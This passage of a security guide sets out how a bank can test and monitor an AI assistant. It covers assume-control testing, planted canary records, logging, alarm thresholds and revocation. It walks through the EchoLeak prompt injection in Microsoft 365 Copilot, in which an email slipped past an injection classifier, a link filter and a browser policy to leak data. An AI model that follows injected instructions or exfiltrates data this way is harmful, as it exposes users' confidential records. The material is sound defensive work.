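*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that people had written independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later researchers found the same pattern in programs written by AI models. In one study of 224 problems and twelve models, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

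If the bank uses the same coding model to write its gate and the gate's tests, both may omit the same case. A different team should write the tests from the refund policy, without seeing the gate's code. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether the layers around an agent fail independently enough to give real assurance, so the bank needs evidence from its own system.

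### A test plan for the bank

In the first test, testers assume that an attacker completely controls the model, so they bypass it and use its connection to the tools to send calls directly from a test customer's session. They request other customers' records, send two refunds at the same moment, supply arguments the tools should reject and call tools in an order that no conversation would produce. The bank passes if every call either fails or does something the bank's rules allow for that customer.

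This assume-control test treats every prompt injection as successful, rather than 13% of them, and measures how much protection remains. Better injections therefore do not make the result out of date, and ordinary software can repeat thousands of calls overnight. The test also matches a principle in Microsoft's (2025) account of its defences against indirect injection, which is to design systems so that even a successful injection does no harm.

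An attacker who controls the model controls what it writes. Testers should therefore replace the assistant's answers with their own text, including links and images, and check that the customer's browser does not contact an outside server. This test does not cover misleading information, such as a false phone number.

Next, the bank tests each control with the others off, using a copy of the system that contains only invented records. With everything on, a working row-level rule can hide a broken gate, because the harmful request fails either way. The bank should send the same harmful requests to each control and compare which ones each control misses. If the gate and the database each miss five requests out of 100, the two together let five through if they miss the same five, but none if their misses don't overlap.

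The bank also needs to test its human approvers. It can occasionally add an invented harmful request to their queue and record whether they reject it, using software to block the request if they approve it. This also gives them some practice at spotting requests they would otherwise rarely see.

The next test requires two customers' accounts. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a tool that should read one user's documents but connects through an account with access to everyone's. A tester with one customer's account might never notice this flaw, because the tool returns the right documents for every ordinary question. Having a second account lets the tester log in as one customer and try to get the other's balance, letters and complaints through the website, the app and the phone line. Asking the same question from each account in quick succession can also reveal a shared cache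 or a database connection that still holds the previous customer's number.

The bank can continue testing after launch by planting false records that no legitimate task needs. It might add an invented customer to the database, an invented complaint to the document index and an invented conversation to the logs, each with a different marker. If a marker appears in an answer or an outgoing request, software raises an alert, and the marker shows which store leaked.

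Suppose the bank plants 100 false customers among 100,000 records, and a thief copies n records at random. The chance that the thief takes at least one false record is about

P = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

If one in every 1,000 customer records at a bank is planted, the chance that a random set of stolen records includes at least one planted record is 63% for 1,000 records and 95% for 3,000, but only 0.1% for a single record. Planted records are therefore good for detecting bulk theft but almost useless against someone who wants one particular customer's balance. They also work only where the bank can see the marker that identifies them, and a model may reword that marker. Other software has to exclude the false customers, or the bank will send them letters and count them in its accounts.

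Finally, the bank repeats the tests whenever a model, tool or permission changes. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, recommends treating a major update as a new version that needs a new security assessment. It also recommends independent testers with relevant skills. If a supplier can update a hosted model without notice, the bank should ask for a fixed version and early access to the next one.

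To test the model itself, the bank can start with public attacks, such as the more than 370,000 prompts Microsoft released from a contest in which over 800 people tried to get past injection defences. It can run these after an update to check whether the assistant has become worse at resisting injection. The bank should also repeat its adaptive tests on a schedule, even if its own system has not changed, because Kurakin and colleagues found that resistance falls as attackers get stronger.

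### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A product with several protections can still leak data. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract confidential data from it by sending the employee an email. The attack only required Copilot to retrieve that email while answering a later question, so the employee did not have to click on anything.

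The flaw became known as EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, use public information to analyse the three protections that failed.

| Protection | Purpose | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Detect malicious instructions in incoming text | Missed instructions that looked like ordinary business text |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from Copilot's answers | Did not recognise every form of link |
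| Browser policy | Load content only from approved sites | Trusted a Microsoft service that could contact other sites |

These three protections used different techniques, and no single fault disabled them all. The researchers got past them one at a time. Multiplying average failure rates would have understated the risk, because someone who finds a gap in a filter may be able to use it every time until somebody closes it.

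Copilot was also allowed to access the files, because the employee had permission to read them. The system put an outsider's email in the same context as those files, then relied on the three protections to prevent a leak. Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack would fail if Copilot never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. This restriction would make Copilot less useful to employees who need to combine such emails with internal information. They did not test any of their proposed remedies.

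Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, without customers having to act, and published an advisory on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw against customers, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that such a leak could happen in a working product, but not that criminals used it.

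In July 2025, Microsoft wrote that when someone reports a flaw, it also looks for variants and tries to block the whole class. This is hard to do completely. In June 2026, Microsoft disclosed another Copilot leak, SearchLeak, which researchers at the security company Varonis had found. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, it combined three weaknesses and again used a trusted Microsoft service to get around the browser policy. This time the victim had to click a link. Microsoft has fixed SearchLeak too, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of active exploitation.

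In an assume-control test, testers could have written Copilot's answers themselves and concentrated on the link filter and the browser policy, without having to find an email that deceived the classifier. For its own assistant, the bank should check whether any approved site can pass a request on to an unapproved one.

### What to log and when to raise an alarm

For each tool call, the bank should log the time, the session, the model's version, the tool, the gate's decision and the rule behind it. It should also log how many records came back, which outside sites the system contacted and who approved the action. ETSI's standard requires operators to log system and user actions, and recommends that they analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour.

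The logs have to come from the system that takes the action. ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, let an attacker steal data from a user's Gmail account. The request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in any log from the user's browser or the employer's computers. If the bank buys a hosted assistant, it needs access to the supplier's logs of tool calls and outgoing requests.

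David C suggests using failed tool calls as an early warning, so the bank has to decide how many failures in a session should trigger an alarm. Suppose 1% of ordinary calls fail, the failures are independent, and each session contains ten calls. The chance of three or more failures in a session is about 0.011%. With 20,000 sessions a day, an alarm set at three failures would produce about two false alarms a day, which staff can easily investigate. A faulty update could cause many more alarms, but the bank would also want to know about the fault.

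The bank should also count failures by customer and by tool, because an attacker can spread attempts over many sessions. When an alarm is raised, the bank should not assume that the customer is the attacker, because the customer may be the victim of an injection in a payment reference. Some attacks produce no failures, because the attacker may have practised on a copy of the system or may use only permitted calls.

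Some events should trigger an alarm the first time they happen, such as the appearance of a planted record or, as in the Instagram case, a reset link sent to an unregistered address.

### The privacy cost of logs

A full log can undo the bank's data minimisation. If the software removes Priya Nair's phone number before sending her message to the model, but logs the original message, the number is now stored in the log. Even a log of what the model received contains balances, payment references and any identifiers that the detector missed. At 20,000 conversations a day, a year's log would hold 7.3 million conversations.

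Keeping too little can also be a problem. A record that `get_balance` ran 400 times does not contain the text that caused the calls, which investigators may need to find an injection and block similar ones. The bank can reduce the conflict between keeping too much and too little by using two logs.

| | Event log | Content log |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Tool calls, decisions, record counts and outside sites | The context and the answer |
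| Customer's identity | A stand-in | Whatever remains in the text |
| Kept for | 13 months | 14 days, or longer for sessions that raised an alarm |
| Access | Security team | Two people together, with a recorded reason |

With these invented limits, the content log would normally hold about 280,000 conversations instead of 7.3 million. The event log should refer to a record without copying its value, because the database already holds it. Replacing a balance with a hash, a code computed from the value, gives little protection by itself, because someone could hash every possible balance and look for a match. The hash therefore needs a secret key that the log's readers do not have.

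Short retention makes it harder to investigate flaws that are discovered late. The EchoLeak fix took several months, and a 14-day content log could not show whether anyone had exploited such a flaw throughout that time. The event log would still list the sites contacted, but that list might look normal if the data had left through a trusted service. The bank could also record the size of each outgoing request, which would reveal some unusual transfers without storing their contents.

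Some organisations may keep full conversations for longer because they have more to lose from an undetected attack. They should tell customers, since ETSI's standard requires operators to explain how they use and store people's data, including whether employees review it. If a model helps analyse the logs, it needs the same restrictions as any other model that reads untrusted text. An injection that failed against the assistant may work against a model that reads logs and has access to other systems.

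### Cutting off access

When an alarm turns out to be real, staff need ways to stop the assistant without closing the whole bank. They could take these steps, from the narrowest to the broadest:

1. End the affected session and cancel its tokens.
2. Set the gate to refuse every call to the affected tool.
3. Stop the identity service from issuing tokens to the assistant.
4. Replace the keys in the credential broker, in case an attacker has copied them.

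Staff should also cancel actions awaiting approval and clear saved answers and permissions. These steps must not depend on telling the model to stop, because an attacker may control it. While the assistant is off, customers can still use the ordinary forms.

Speed limits the damage. If a staff assistant can read at most ten customers' records a minute, the greatest possible loss is

10 × (minutes to notice + minutes to cut off access)

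If staff notice after 20 minutes and the last token expires five minutes later, the attacker gets at most 250 records. With a key that works for 90 days, an unnoticed attacker could take all 100,000 in a week at the same rate.

The employee on duty at night needs authority to use these switches without waiting for a manager. A false alarm might interrupt the service for an hour, but that is usually less harmful than leaving an attacker connected. ETSI's standard requires operators to create, test and maintain plans for incidents and recovery. A rehearsal should measure how long it takes for all tool calls to fail after someone uses the switches, including calls made with cancelled tokens.

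### Evidence for an assessor

An assessor should ask for dated test results, including failures and what the bank changed afterwards, because a policy document shows only what the bank intended to do.

Two published lists can help to organise the questions. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published TS 104 223 in April 2025. ETSI (2025) describes it as 13 principles, expanded into 72 more detailed items, covering a system's life from design to disposal. It became a European standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025, and the table below uses the EN numbering. The standard uses "shall" for requirements, such as limited permissions and an incident plan, and "should" for recommendations, such as independent testers.

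The other is OWASP's 2026 list for language model applications. OWASP (2026) says it checked its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, an agent security company, says the ranking and the incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency, and he recommends that companies start by limiting what a deceived agent can reach. Zenity has a commercial interest in that advice, but the calculation comparing 100,000 records with one supports it.

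According to SC Media, the list starts with prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. It then covers the supply chain, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (such as running up a company's computing bill), misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling. The controls in the table do little about the supply chain or poisoned training data, so an assessor needs separate evidence on those.

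| Control | Evidence to ask for | ETSI provision | OWASP risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's resistance to attack | Adaptive test results for this assistant, with the number of attempts | 5.2.5-2 | Prompt injection |
| Data minimisation | Permitted fields for each task, compared with a sample of real contexts | No close match | Sensitive information disclosure |
| Permission checks on records | Results of the two-account test on databases, documents and caches | 5.1.2-6 | Sensitive information disclosure, vector and embedding weaknesses |
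| Identity checks | Failed attempts to redirect a code or reset link, for every route | 5.2.2-1 | Excessive agency |
| Policy gate | Results of the assume-control test, with the other controls off and then on | 5.1.2-6 | Excessive agency |
| Human validation | Share of invented harmful requests that approvers rejected, and their daily workload | 5.1.4-3 | Excessive agency |
| Logging and alarms | An alert from a planted record, and a list of who has read the content log | 5.4.2-1, 5.4.2-2 | Sensitive information disclosure |
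| Revocation | Time until the last tool call failed in the latest rehearsal | 5.2.2-5 | Excessive agency |
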